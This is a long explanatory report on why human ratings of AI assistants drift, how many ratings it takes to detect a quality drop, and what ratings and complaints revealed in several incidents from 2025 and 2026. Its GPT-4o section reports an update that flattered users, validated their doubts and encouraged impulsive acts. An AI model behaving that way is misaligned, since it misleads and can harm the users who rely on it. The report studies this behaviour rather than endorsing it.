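Voters might reject more answers because their threshold has risen, or because they read more closely and notice flaws they used to miss, which lowers the quality they perceive. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier in either case. But the answers might also have got worse, for example because people were asking harder questions. The steady preferences do not rule this out, since harder questions could lower the quality of both models' answers equally.

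### Prompts, page changes and new voters

Chen and colleagues tested other explanations by repeating the calculation on different subsets of votes and with different statistical adjustments. The table shows some of the results.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All pairs of unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
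| Easy English prompts with a single question and answer | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Only within periods when the code of the voting page did not change | 1.03 |
| Same voter identifier, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same identifier judging the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise appears in every row, so no single measured change explains all of it. Some of these changes may explain part of it, because the rise is smaller, about 1 point a month, in the strictest tests of the models and the page.

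A change in prompts is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the log contains no text, only labels that an AI model attached to each prompt, such as whether it called for problem-solving. People could have asked harder questions that received the same labels. Chen and colleagues estimated that unmeasured features of prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to account for the whole rise. That estimate assumes that prompts could explain only slightly more of the variation in votes than the labels already do. If prompts could explain 10% of the variation, the figure would drop to 2.7. A subset of frequently repeated prompts showed a rise of 1.61 points a month, but it had so few votes that the true figure could be zero.

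A fixed model can also behave differently if the company running it changes its standing instructions. The researchers looked for signs of this in 40 models by checking whether the length of their answers changed. Only 8 had stable lengths by the researchers' strict rule, but "both are bad" votes also rose when those 8 were compared with each other.

The rise remained when voters were compared with their own earlier votes, so stricter newcomers replacing more lenient early users cannot alone explain it. New voters were also stricter from their first recorded vote, and each month later that a voter arrived added 1.25 percentage points to their chance of rejecting both answers.

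However, the voter identifiers come from voters' network addresses. A family or an office can share an address, and one person can vote from different addresses at home, at work and on a phone. One voter could therefore seem to become stricter when a strict student has taken over from a lenient flatmate, and an apparent newcomer could be a regular visitor who has changed internet provider.

Very large shared networks probably don't explain the pattern, because excluding the most active 1% of identifiers lowered the rise within identifiers only from 1.90 to 1.83 points. But the comparison covers only the 6% of identifiers that appeared over at least a month, and people who keep returning to a chatbot comparison site may not be typical users. Individual people probably became stricter, but proving this would require having known people rate the same saved answers again at a later date.

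### Correcting for a shared change

The change was similar across models, so researchers can correct for it. For each of 18 models with many votes, Chen and colleagues measured how verdicts changed from month to month on pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted those changes from the verdicts on pairs that did. Before the correction, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was statistically significant for 17 of the 18 models. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

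Suppose rejections of a developer's assistant rise by 8 points over four months, while rejections of unchanged models rise by 6. Only about 2 points of the increase would then need an explanation specific to the assistant. Without the unchanged models for comparison, the developer might blame a recent update for all 8.

The correction would also remove the effect of harder prompts or a new page design, as long as these affected every model about equally. That is useful to a developer, who mainly wants to know whether the assistant has changed. But it means the correction's success is not evidence that voters' standards caused the rise.

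### Why standards might rise

Psychologists offer two related explanations for why people would become harder to please. Expectation-confirmation theory, based on Richard Oliver's work from 1980, attributes disappointment to unmet expectations. Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, from 1964, holds that people judge each new thing against a reference point formed from everything similar they have experienced. For example, someone who has used assistants whose answers deserved 5, 6 and 7 out of 10 might have a reference point of 6. After they try two better assistants, at 8 and 9, their reference point would rise to 7. An answer worth 6.5 would then seem below average, although it would have seemed above average before.

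Chen and colleagues point out that research in the first tradition usually measures what people expect of a product they already use. Under Helson's theory, progress in other products can change people's standard, so an old version of GPT-4 could seem worse to someone who has been using a newer model from another company. This effect would also explain why newcomers were stricter from the start, since many had probably used better assistants before they first voted.

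If this theory is right, the reference point seems to move slowly. Arena chose which models each voter saw, and seeing a stronger model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next. But some of the rise in "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs came in jumps, of about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 and almost 9 points in August 2024, when traffic to the site also surged. A slow change in expectations doesn't easily explain such jumps. Leaving out the August surge lowers the average rise only slightly, to 1.56 points a month.

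The study also has no record of which other AI systems the voters had used. The average quality of the models on Arena rose in almost a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily during those months would fit the data about as well.

People's idea of a bad answer may also widen when bad answers become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed this effect with colored dots in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). Students looked at 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and they started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix did not change.

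The effect persisted when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told students to be consistent and offered $10 to the five who did best. It also occurred in another experiment with a more complex judgment, in which 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

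If raters of AI answers react similarly, an assistant that stops making serious mistakes will get more low marks for minor ones. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead, students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. Raters who see bad answers more often might likewise start to accept borderline ones, which would hide part of a drop in quality. They would probably still recognize an obvious failure, because the students' judgments changed mainly for dots near the middle of the color range.

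The effect may not occur in every kind of judgment. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes later experiments in which people's standards shifted when they judged women's body size but not men's. The shift also shrank or disappeared when the rare category came to include more extreme examples. An assistant's failures might likewise become rarer but more extreme. Rarity can also make people less vigilant, and in visual searches they often miss targets that seldom appear. A rater who has not seen an invented court case for weeks may stop looking for one.

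### When standards fall

Ratings in online marketplaces have drifted the other way. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that sellers' average ratings rose over time in five marketplaces. One was a website where employers hire freelancers for remote work. According to their 2020 draft, freelancers' average rating there rose from 3.74 stars out of five in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%.

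Some of the rise in ratings may reflect improvements in the site and its freelancers. To separate better work from more lenient rating, Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict a star rating from the written comments. For later reviews, the model predicted a smaller rise than had occurred. They attributed more than half of the increase over six years to lower standards. A 2017 draft of the paper put the share at no less than 35 to 45%, so the figure depends on the method. The researchers also found that employers who called a freelancer's work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

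For about nine months, the site also asked employers for a private rating that freelancers would not see. Private ratings fell, while public ratings of the same jobs by the same employers rose slightly. Anyone who followed only the public ratings would have missed the decline in satisfaction. The private ratings don't show whether the work got worse, since the employers might have become more demanding.

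Employers seem to have raised their public scores to avoid hurting freelancers. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the person again, 28.4% publicly gave more than four stars. When the site began to publish averages of the private ratings, those ratings started to rise immediately, but the tone of written comments changed little. Freelancers could not see who had given which private score, so sympathy is a likelier reason for the rise than fear of retaliation. Sympathy can also keep pushing scores up, because once almost everyone has five stars, a four does more damage and employers become more reluctant to give one.

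Raters should feel this pressure much less when they rate AI, but it could return if they believe a low score will harm a person, such as a human agent who works alongside the chatbot. The marketplace evidence shows that standards can fall for years without anyone intending it, but it does not show that they are falling for AI assistants.

### Trained markers

Examination boards train their markers and give them written criteria, which should make standards more stable. The evidence suggests this works fairly well for overall results but less well for individual markers.

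*A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, by the test-scoring company Measurement Inc., reports how marking standards in school tests changed from one round to the next. Standards in mathematics were fairly stable. In English, markers became slightly stricter on short answers and on some qualities of essays, but moderately more lenient on other essay qualities. The combined effect on a student's final score was less than one point, on tests with scales spanning 432 to 582 points. The company was describing its own field of work, but such a small effect is plausible when machine-scored questions, trained markers and opposite changes all limit the effect of drift. A developer who asks for only one overall rating has no other questions to reduce that effect.

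Individual markers can change more than the average does. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the markers of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Their severity and consistency varied so much that both were difficult to predict from one sitting to the next. A severity adjustment calculated for a rater last year may therefore be wrong this year.

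Hoskens and Wilson (2001) found in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* that markers' severity on an exam essay drifted towards the mean over five successive periods. If strict markers become more lenient and lenient ones stricter, the average score may hardly change, and the markers will agree more. If only the strict markers change, the average rises.

Experience does not seem to prevent these changes. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) compared new markers, experienced markers and team leaders. The three groups were about equally accurate and changed in similar ways over time, though individual markers' accuracy varied considerably.

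### Changes within one session

Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, distinguished between markers who gradually depart from agreed criteria during a session and markers who apply the criteria differently in separate sessions. A developer who looks only at daily averages can miss changes within a session.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for such changes in CIFAR-10H, a public dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. The correct category was known, so the researchers could compare each worker's accuracy on the first and second hundred pictures. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers, nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks.

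One worker was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then became much less accurate. Another, who passed nine of the ten attention checks, dropped to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and then recovered. Other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the drops probably came from lapses in attention rather than harder pictures.

Such large declines affected only 0.7% of workers, and average accuracy was 94.9%. Checking a long answer for errors takes more time and effort than sorting pictures, so tiredness might matter more, but these data cannot show how much. They also measure mistakes rather than strictness. A tired rater of AI answers might overlook errors and score too high, or lose patience and score too low.

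In skilled work, changes over a single morning can be larger. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in workshops. They correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free cases in the early morning but only 71.7% by late morning, so their false-alarm rate rose.

The order in which raters see answers can therefore make one version seem better than the other. If a developer has raters score 100 answers from the old version and then 100 from the new one, any change in how the raters score during the session will raise or lower the new version's scores. Mixing the two sets in random order spreads the effect across both versions.

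### False alarms and hidden drops

Rising standards make an unchanged assistant seem to be getting worse. Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall of two percentage points in the share of answers that users find acceptable. If acceptance fell as fast as "both are bad" votes rose on Arena, it would fall by that much in about five weeks even if the assistant stayed the same. The comparison is rough because Arena's voters were rejecting two answers at once. Still, a developer who compared this month's figure with last year's could easily investigate a decline in quality that had not happened. Public complaints that a chatbot has "got dumber" may also reflect rising standards rather than worse answers.

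Rising standards can also hide progress from someone who looks only at how often raters reject both answers. Across all votes on Arena, including those on new models, 19.4% were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Yet Chen and colleagues calculated that a typical August 2024 model would be expected to score about 78% against a typical May 2023 model, counting a tie as half a win.

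Raters' standards can fall over time and hide a real drop in quality. Freelancers' average rating rose by about 0.12 stars a year, perhaps half of it because employers became more lenient. Judging by the ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would lower an assistant's rating by less than 0.08 points. If its raters became more lenient at the same pace as the employers, that would offset the drop in about 16 months. With enough ratings, a sudden fall of the same size would still show in the first month, but a gradual one might never appear in the average.

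## How many ratings does it take to reveal a drop?

Even if raters keep a steady standard, the share of thumbs-up ratings varies by chance from one batch to the next. If it falls from 90% to 88%, a developer has to judge whether the answers got worse or the second batch just happened to include more dissatisfied users.

A developer can calculate how many ratings to collect once they choose how much risk of error to accept. According to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025), researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists and a 20% chance of missing a difference of the size they care about (80% statistical power). These conventions treat a false alarm as worse than a miss. A developer who is more worried about shipping a bad update might reverse that priority, but the calculations below use 80% power and a two-sided 5%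 test, which looks for a change in either direction.

### Thumbs ratings and diluted faults

The number of ratings needed for each version is approximately:

*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *n* | The number of ratings of each version |
| *p*₁, *p*₂ | The true thumbs-up shares of the old and new versions |
| *z*ₐ | 1.96, for a two-sided 5% test |
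| *z*ᵦ | 0.84, for 80% power |

For a fall from 90% to 88%, the square bracket is 0.196 and the squared difference is 0.0004. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by 7.85, the square of the sum of the two *z* values, gives about 3,800 ratings of each version. Large differences need far fewer. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used the same formula to plan a comparison of two kinds of medicine supplier. Earlier research had found failure rates of 12.3% and 28.2%, so 97 samples from each group were enough.

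Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving a drop roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to detect it. This matters most for faults that affect only a small share of requests, as some real faults have. Suppose a fault affects 5% of requests and cuts approval of those answers from 90% to 70%. Overall approval falls by only one percentage point, because the other 95% of requests are unaffected. If raters notice only half of the faults, it falls by half a point.

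A developer must serve many more answers than the number of ratings it needs, because few users rate. The Asta team received thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of its reports. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found a rate of 0.6% for a coding assistant inside Google.

| Change | Overall thumbs-up share | Ratings of each version | Answers served, if users rate 2% | Answers served, if users rate 0.6% |
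|---|---|---|---|---|
| General decline | 90% to 88% | 3,800 | 190,000 | 630,000 |
| Fault in 5% of requests | 90% to 89% | 14,700 | 735,000 | 2.5 million |
| Same fault, half noticed | 90% to 89.5% | 57,700 | 2.9 million | 9.6 million |

A chatbot that answers tens of millions of questions a day could collect these 14,700 ratings within hours, but a smaller product could take years. The 372 developers whom Nam and colleagues sampled left about 200 thumbs ratings in nine weeks. At that rate, they would need almost 13 years to supply all 14,700.

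The formula also assumes that ratings are independent. If each user rates ten answers and some users are habitually generous, ten ratings from one user carry less information than ten from different users. With a correlation of 0.2 between ratings by the same user, the number needed rises by a factor of 2.8 (1 + 9 × 0.2), from 14,700 to about 41,000.

A developer needs far fewer ratings if it compares only the kind of request that the fault affects. If it suspected a fault in answers to spreadsheet questions, it could detect a fall from 90% to 70% in those answers with about 60 ratings of each version. If spreadsheet questions made up 5% of traffic, collecting those 60 would take about 1,200 ratings overall. A developer that didn't know where to look could test 20 kinds of request separately, but at a 5% significance level it would expect one false alarm even if nothing had changed. Using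 a 0.25% level for each kind would bring the overall risk of a false alarm back to about 5%. The developer would then need about 110 ratings of the faulty kind, or 2,200 in all, which is still less than a sixth of 14,700. This works only if the developer's categories happen to match the fault.

### The users who choose to rate

Users who rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may not represent those who don't. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) warns that satisfied and dissatisfied users press a feedback button more often than neutral ones. Prompting people to respond brings in some who would have stayed silent but annoys others, so no feedback channel gives a representative sample. Sharma and colleagues similarly warn that the Claude ratings they studied may over-represent very good and very bad answers.

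Suppose users like 90% of an assistant's answers, and rate 1% of the answers they like and 3% of those they dislike. Out of 10,000 answers, the developer receives 90 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, so 75% of the ratings are positive. If users come to like only 88% of answers but rate them at the same rates, 71% of the ratings are positive. Both figures understate satisfaction, but the share of positive ratings falls by four percentage points when satisfaction falls by two. Self-selection can therefore make a drop easier to see, as long as it stays constant.

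The share of positive ratings can mislead when users change how often they rate. If disappointed users began to rate 4% of the answers they disliked, perhaps because the thumbs-down button became more prominent, the share would fall from 75% to 69% with no change in satisfaction. If satisfaction fell to 88% while disappointed users rated only 2.4% of the answers they disliked, the share would stay at 75%. Disappointed users might rate less because they have given up on the product. Nam and colleagues found weak evidence that such users leave. Developers whose messages to the assistant were more negative over four weeks were slightly less likely to use it in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15 between the tone of their messages and their return.

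One remedy is to estimate how likely each person is to respond and give more weight to responses from the kinds of people who rarely do. *USM* (2024) applies this to surveys in a recommendation system. The weighting corrects for differences the developer can observe, such as how often someone uses the product, but it can't fully correct for the most important one, which is whether a silent user liked the answer.

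The Claude ratings show how far a thumbs-up share can move for reasons other than chance. Sharma and colleagues analyzed about 42,900 ratings from each full month. With that many ratings, chance alone would produce a difference of more than about half a point between two months only 5% of the time. The share went from 83.5% in August 2025 to 81.2% in September and 83.7% in October. Something had changed, but it is impossible to tell from the totals whether it was the answers, the users or what they were asking about. The proportion of rated conversations about software development fell over the study, so the mix of topics was changing. If an unchanged assistant's share can move by a point or two from month to month, a developer comparing months could have millions of ratings and still not know whether a one-point fall meant the answers had got worse.

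### Preference judgments

Suppose raters choose between the old and new versions' answers to the same prompt. Let *f* be the share of prompts on which the new version's answer is worse, and *d* the probability that a rater notices when it is. Raters who notice pick the old version's answer, and everyone else guesses. The old version then wins half the time on unaffected prompts and (1 + *d*)/2 of the time on affected ones, so its overall share of wins is 0.5 + *fd*/2.

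Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of comparisons needed, leaving out ties:

*n* ≈ (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² / 4*δ*²

Here *δ* (delta) is the distance of the win rate from 50%, which in this example is *fd*/2. If one answer in ten is worse and raters always notice, the old version wins 55% of the time, and about 780 comparisons are enough. If they notice 40% of the time, it wins 52% of the time, and the developer needs about 4,900 comparisons. The number needed depends as much on how often raters notice faults as on how common the faults are, and raters are poor at noticing many factual errors.

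Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 votes on Arena, not counting ties. In the median pair, the stronger model won about 82% of the time, a difference that a few dozen votes would reveal. But in six pairs, the stronger model won no more than 60% of the time. A typical pair in that group would need about 380 votes at 80% power, or about 500 at the 90% that Lee uses. The comparisons were mostly between different models, and two successive versions of one product are likely to be closer in quality. Lee concludes that comparisons are often inconclusive because there are too few votes, not because the models are equal.

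Lee also asked whether choosing prompts carefully could reduce the number of votes needed. When a difference is spread thinly across all kinds of prompt, Lee proved that dividing the votes in the prompts' natural proportions is close to the best possible. If the difference is concentrated in a few kinds, a small first round of votes can find them, and the remaining votes can go to those kinds. Lee also argues that carefully selected prompts make differences between models larger, but the evidence is mixed. Win rates varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, than on Arena. But their median distance from 50% was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points, against 32.1), although the two figures cover different sets of model pairs.

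More comparisons reduce the effect of chance, but no number of them will reveal a drop if *d* is zero, because the old version then wins only half the time. A bias towards the worse answer is more dangerous, because more comparisons can then make a wrong result more likely. Suppose raters notice one fault in ten and, when they miss it, choose the faulty answer 70% of the time because it sounds more confident. If a tenth of the new version's answers have faults, the old version wins only 48.7% of comparisons. After about 11,600 comparisons, the developer has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in favor of the new version, even though it is worse.

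### Scoring the same questions twice

Automatic tests can detect much smaller drops. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares models with versions altered to run more efficiently, in some cases by quantization. Both versions answered the same set of up to 25,282 questions with checkable answers. The researchers looked only at the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, rather than comparing total scores. If the versions are equally good, each should be right on about half of these questions. The method adapts a statistical test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

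Pairing helps because some questions are harder than others. If each version answered its own random set, one might score lower just because it drew harder questions. When both answer the same set, both usually get a hard question wrong, so it doesn't affect the difference between their scores. If two versions each get about half the questions right and disagree on 10% of them, pairing cuts the variance of the difference to a fifth, so the developer needs only a fifth as many questions.

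Kübler and colleagues highlight a drop of 0.3 percentage points that they detected in a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model using about 20,000 questions, but the evidence for it is marginal. Their main test gave a 2.5% probability of so large a drop by chance, but it checked only for declines, and a two-sided test would have narrowly missed the 5% threshold. The researchers also flagged a model if any one of three tests crossed the threshold, which raises the risk of a false alarm. By that rule, even a drop of 0.11 points in a version of a smaller Llama model counts as significant, although the main test put the probability of a drop that large by chance at 21%. The evidence is much stronger for a drop of 0.8 points in another version of the smaller model, which would happen by chance about once in 60,000 tries. The tests also raised no false alarms for four variants in which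 the same model was rerun or moved to other hardware or software, even though 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers switched between correct and incorrect.

Detecting a 0.3-point drop with 80% power in a two-sided test would take about 36,000 questions if both versions answered the same ones and disagreed as rarely as the two 70-billion-parameter versions did (4.2% of the time). If each version answered a separate random set, it would take about 430,000 questions per version.

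Ordinary thumbs ratings can't be paired this way, since each user asks a different question and usually sees only one version's answer. Paid raters can score both versions' answers to the same prompts, and preference judgments are paired by design. Pairing is likely to save fewer ratings with people, because the same person may score the same answer differently on two occasions, which adds differences unrelated to quality.

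### How small published evaluations have been

Published human evaluations of AI-written text have rarely included enough ratings to detect small differences. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language technology. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 or fewer items, most often with three ratings per item. The researchers then simulated such experiments, using earlier datasets to estimate how much ratings vary across raters and items. With the variation found in most of those datasets, an experiment with three raters and 100 items had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than a fifth of the scale.

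On a scale from 1 to 5, a fifth of the range is 0.8 points. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the gap in satisfaction between correct and fabricated answers was about 0.77 points. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the most common design could miss a change from all correct answers to all fabricated ones.

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer the second of two systems. A sample of 100 people would reveal the preference more than 80% of the time, and a sample of 25 about 30% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must prefer the second system for the result to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true 65%.

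Most researchers analyze ratings as if the step from 1 to 2 were equal to the step from 4 to 5, which can waste some of the information they collect. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) compared this method with an ordinal model, which assumes that raters sort a continuous impression into categories with unevenly spaced cut-offs. In simulations, the ordinal model detected differences about as well with 50 items as the usual method did with 100. The simulated scores came from an ordinal model, which favored that method, so the reduction in items needed may be smaller with real raters.

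Practice has changed little since. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation and notes that better models differ less often or more subtly, so researchers need more judgments to tell them apart. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer AI-written texts. Among those that gave the figures, the median was 170 items and three raters. Only 9% of the papers reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none reported calculating in advance how many items they needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds no widely adopted method for deciding how many items people should review.

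A study that collects one preference judgment on each of 170 prompts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if raters prefer the better version about 61% of the time. Even if raters noticed every fault, a new version would lose by that much only if its answers were worse on more than a fifth of prompts.

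## What did ratings and complaints show when deployed systems got worse?

Companies with millions of users can collect far more ratings than a research team can. But in four cases from 2025 and 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic confirmed faults in a deployed product, and neither published figures showing that a fall in average ratings had exposed them. Users' written complaints did more to reveal the faults, while automatic tests often missed them at first. In a fifth case, most voters in a poll said Google's Gemini had got worse, but Google has not confirmed a fault.

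### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model it then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The update had done well in an A/B test, OpenAI's usual trial of a new version on a small group of users. Automatic tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good too. But some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the favorable test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

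Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were concerned about a change in tone and style. But a New York Times investigation, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, found that the team responsible for the model's tone had called a version labelled "HH" too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. HH had won the A/B tests because users came back to ChatGPT more often. If that is right, user retention, like the ratings, was higher for the worse version.

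The automatic tests had little chance of catching the problem, because none of those that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has not said whether thumbs ratings fell over the weekend or whether other feedback led to the decision. The company had expected the change to be subtle and had not drawn attention to it, so an announcement probably did not prompt the complaints.

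The favorable test and the quick backlash could both have accurately reflected what users thought. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People may enjoy compliments at first but find them annoying after repeated use. The complaints could also have come from a minority, while the average user preferred the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so half a million people would have complained if only one in a thousand did. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell whether either explanation is correct.

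After the rollback, OpenAI said it would block a release based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. This case supports that policy, but it is only one case. To judge how much to trust such impressions, we would also need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models overlapped in late summer 2025. The table draws on the company's explanation, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), and its incident log, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025).

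| Fault | When | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long documents | August 5 to September 4 | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| An error in the settings of some servers | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
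| A compiler bug affecting how the model picks its next word | Late August to September 12 | Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 | The most likely word sometimes dropped out of consideration |

The routing bug affected some people much more than others. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go to the same server.

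By late August, developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some suspected that Anthropic was limiting the models' performance or had quietly replaced them. The developers were right that quality had fallen, but Anthropic says the bugs were the only cause and that it never lowers quality because of demand. Outsiders had reason to doubt the complaints at the time. On August 30, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, remarked that complaints of this kind often turn out to be unfounded.

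Anthropic's automatic tests missed the problems users were reporting. One reason, according to a passage Willison quotes, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, if Claude writes a faulty line of code, sees the error message and corrects the line, a test that checks only the finished program will count this as a success, even though the user saw the mistake. The compiler bug was also erratic, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

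Complaints rose sharply on August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic did not immediately connect the complaints to the change. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other, and privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. On September 9, the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the first bugs.

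The thumbs ratings that Sharma and colleagues analyzed cover the same months and are the closest thing to a public series of ratings for any of these cases. The thumbs-up share was almost the same in August, when all three bugs were present for at least part of the month, and in October, after Anthropic had fixed them.

The share was more than two points lower in September, but the bugs probably explain only part of that. The routing problem was worst from August 29 to September 4. Even if it had stayed at its peak rate for the first four days of September, it would have affected only about 2% of that month's Sonnet 4 requests, and some of those answers would still have been good enough to get a thumbs-up. The other two bugs and publicity about the problems may also have contributed to the fall.

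### Codex, October 2025

OpenAI's Codex is an agent that edits and runs code for users. Complaints that it was performing worse increased around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched a new Codex model, GPT-5-Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation of these complaints. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics had immediately shown a problem. Tibo does not say whether those metrics included ratings.

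The team made it easier to send feedback from inside Codex. Users could label a result as good or bad and describe what had happened, and engineers could trace a report to the machine that had produced the answer. Soon the team was sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the version that customers used, and a small group spent a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one.

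The team found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results in tests. The team's statistical models, which related hourly retention to details of each request such as the software version and the hardware, gave some support to this finding. A separate bug sometimes made Codex change language mid-answer, for example from English to Korean. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

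Other problems came from the way people used Codex. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, Codex writes a summary and continues from that. Tests confirmed that Codex performed worse the more often it did this in a session, and a growing share of sessions included at least one summary. Users were also connecting more outside tools, and OpenAI's tests favored simple setups. People could therefore get worse results from a model that had not changed, and a test that always used short conversations would not have detected this.

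More people were using Codex, and they were using it more often, so complaints would probably have increased even if the chance of a bad result had stayed the same.

Some users complained that tasks were taking much longer, although the company's measurements showed that Codex's response times had improved overall. When engineers looked at individual reports, they found sessions in which the model had kept retrying a task and allowing more time for each attempt. The complaints and the measurements could both be correct, because responses could arrive faster while some tasks took longer to finish.

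OpenAI's investigators also found that neither web search nor changes to the standing instructions over the previous two months had made results worse. Users' complaints had led OpenAI to real faults, but those faults do not amount to the steady, general decline that some people thought they had seen.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Another wave of complaints came in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes, which also affected two related products.

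The first change was deliberate. On March 4, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the change had produced slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The tests had detected the drop, but the company had underestimated how much users would mind it.

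The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard its old reasoning once. Instead, it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, so Claude lost the record of why it had done things and repeated itself. Human and automated code reviews, use by Anthropic's own staff and several kinds of software tests all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed the bug on April 10.

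On April 16, Anthropic told Claude Code to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

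Anthropic does not say how many questions that test had or give a margin of error, so the drop could be due to chance, although a similar result for two models makes that less likely.

Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, but at first it found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. The company published its explanation only after April 20, about seven weeks after the first change.

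Meanwhile, according to LeadDev, one user, an AMD director named Laurenzo, analyzed logs from 6,852 Claude Code sessions and concluded that Claude had become more likely to edit files without reading them first. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (posting as bcherny) replied that one suspected change only hid Claude's reasoning from view and did not affect the reasoning itself. Fortune (2026) reported that he also rejected speculation that Anthropic had weakened the model on purpose.

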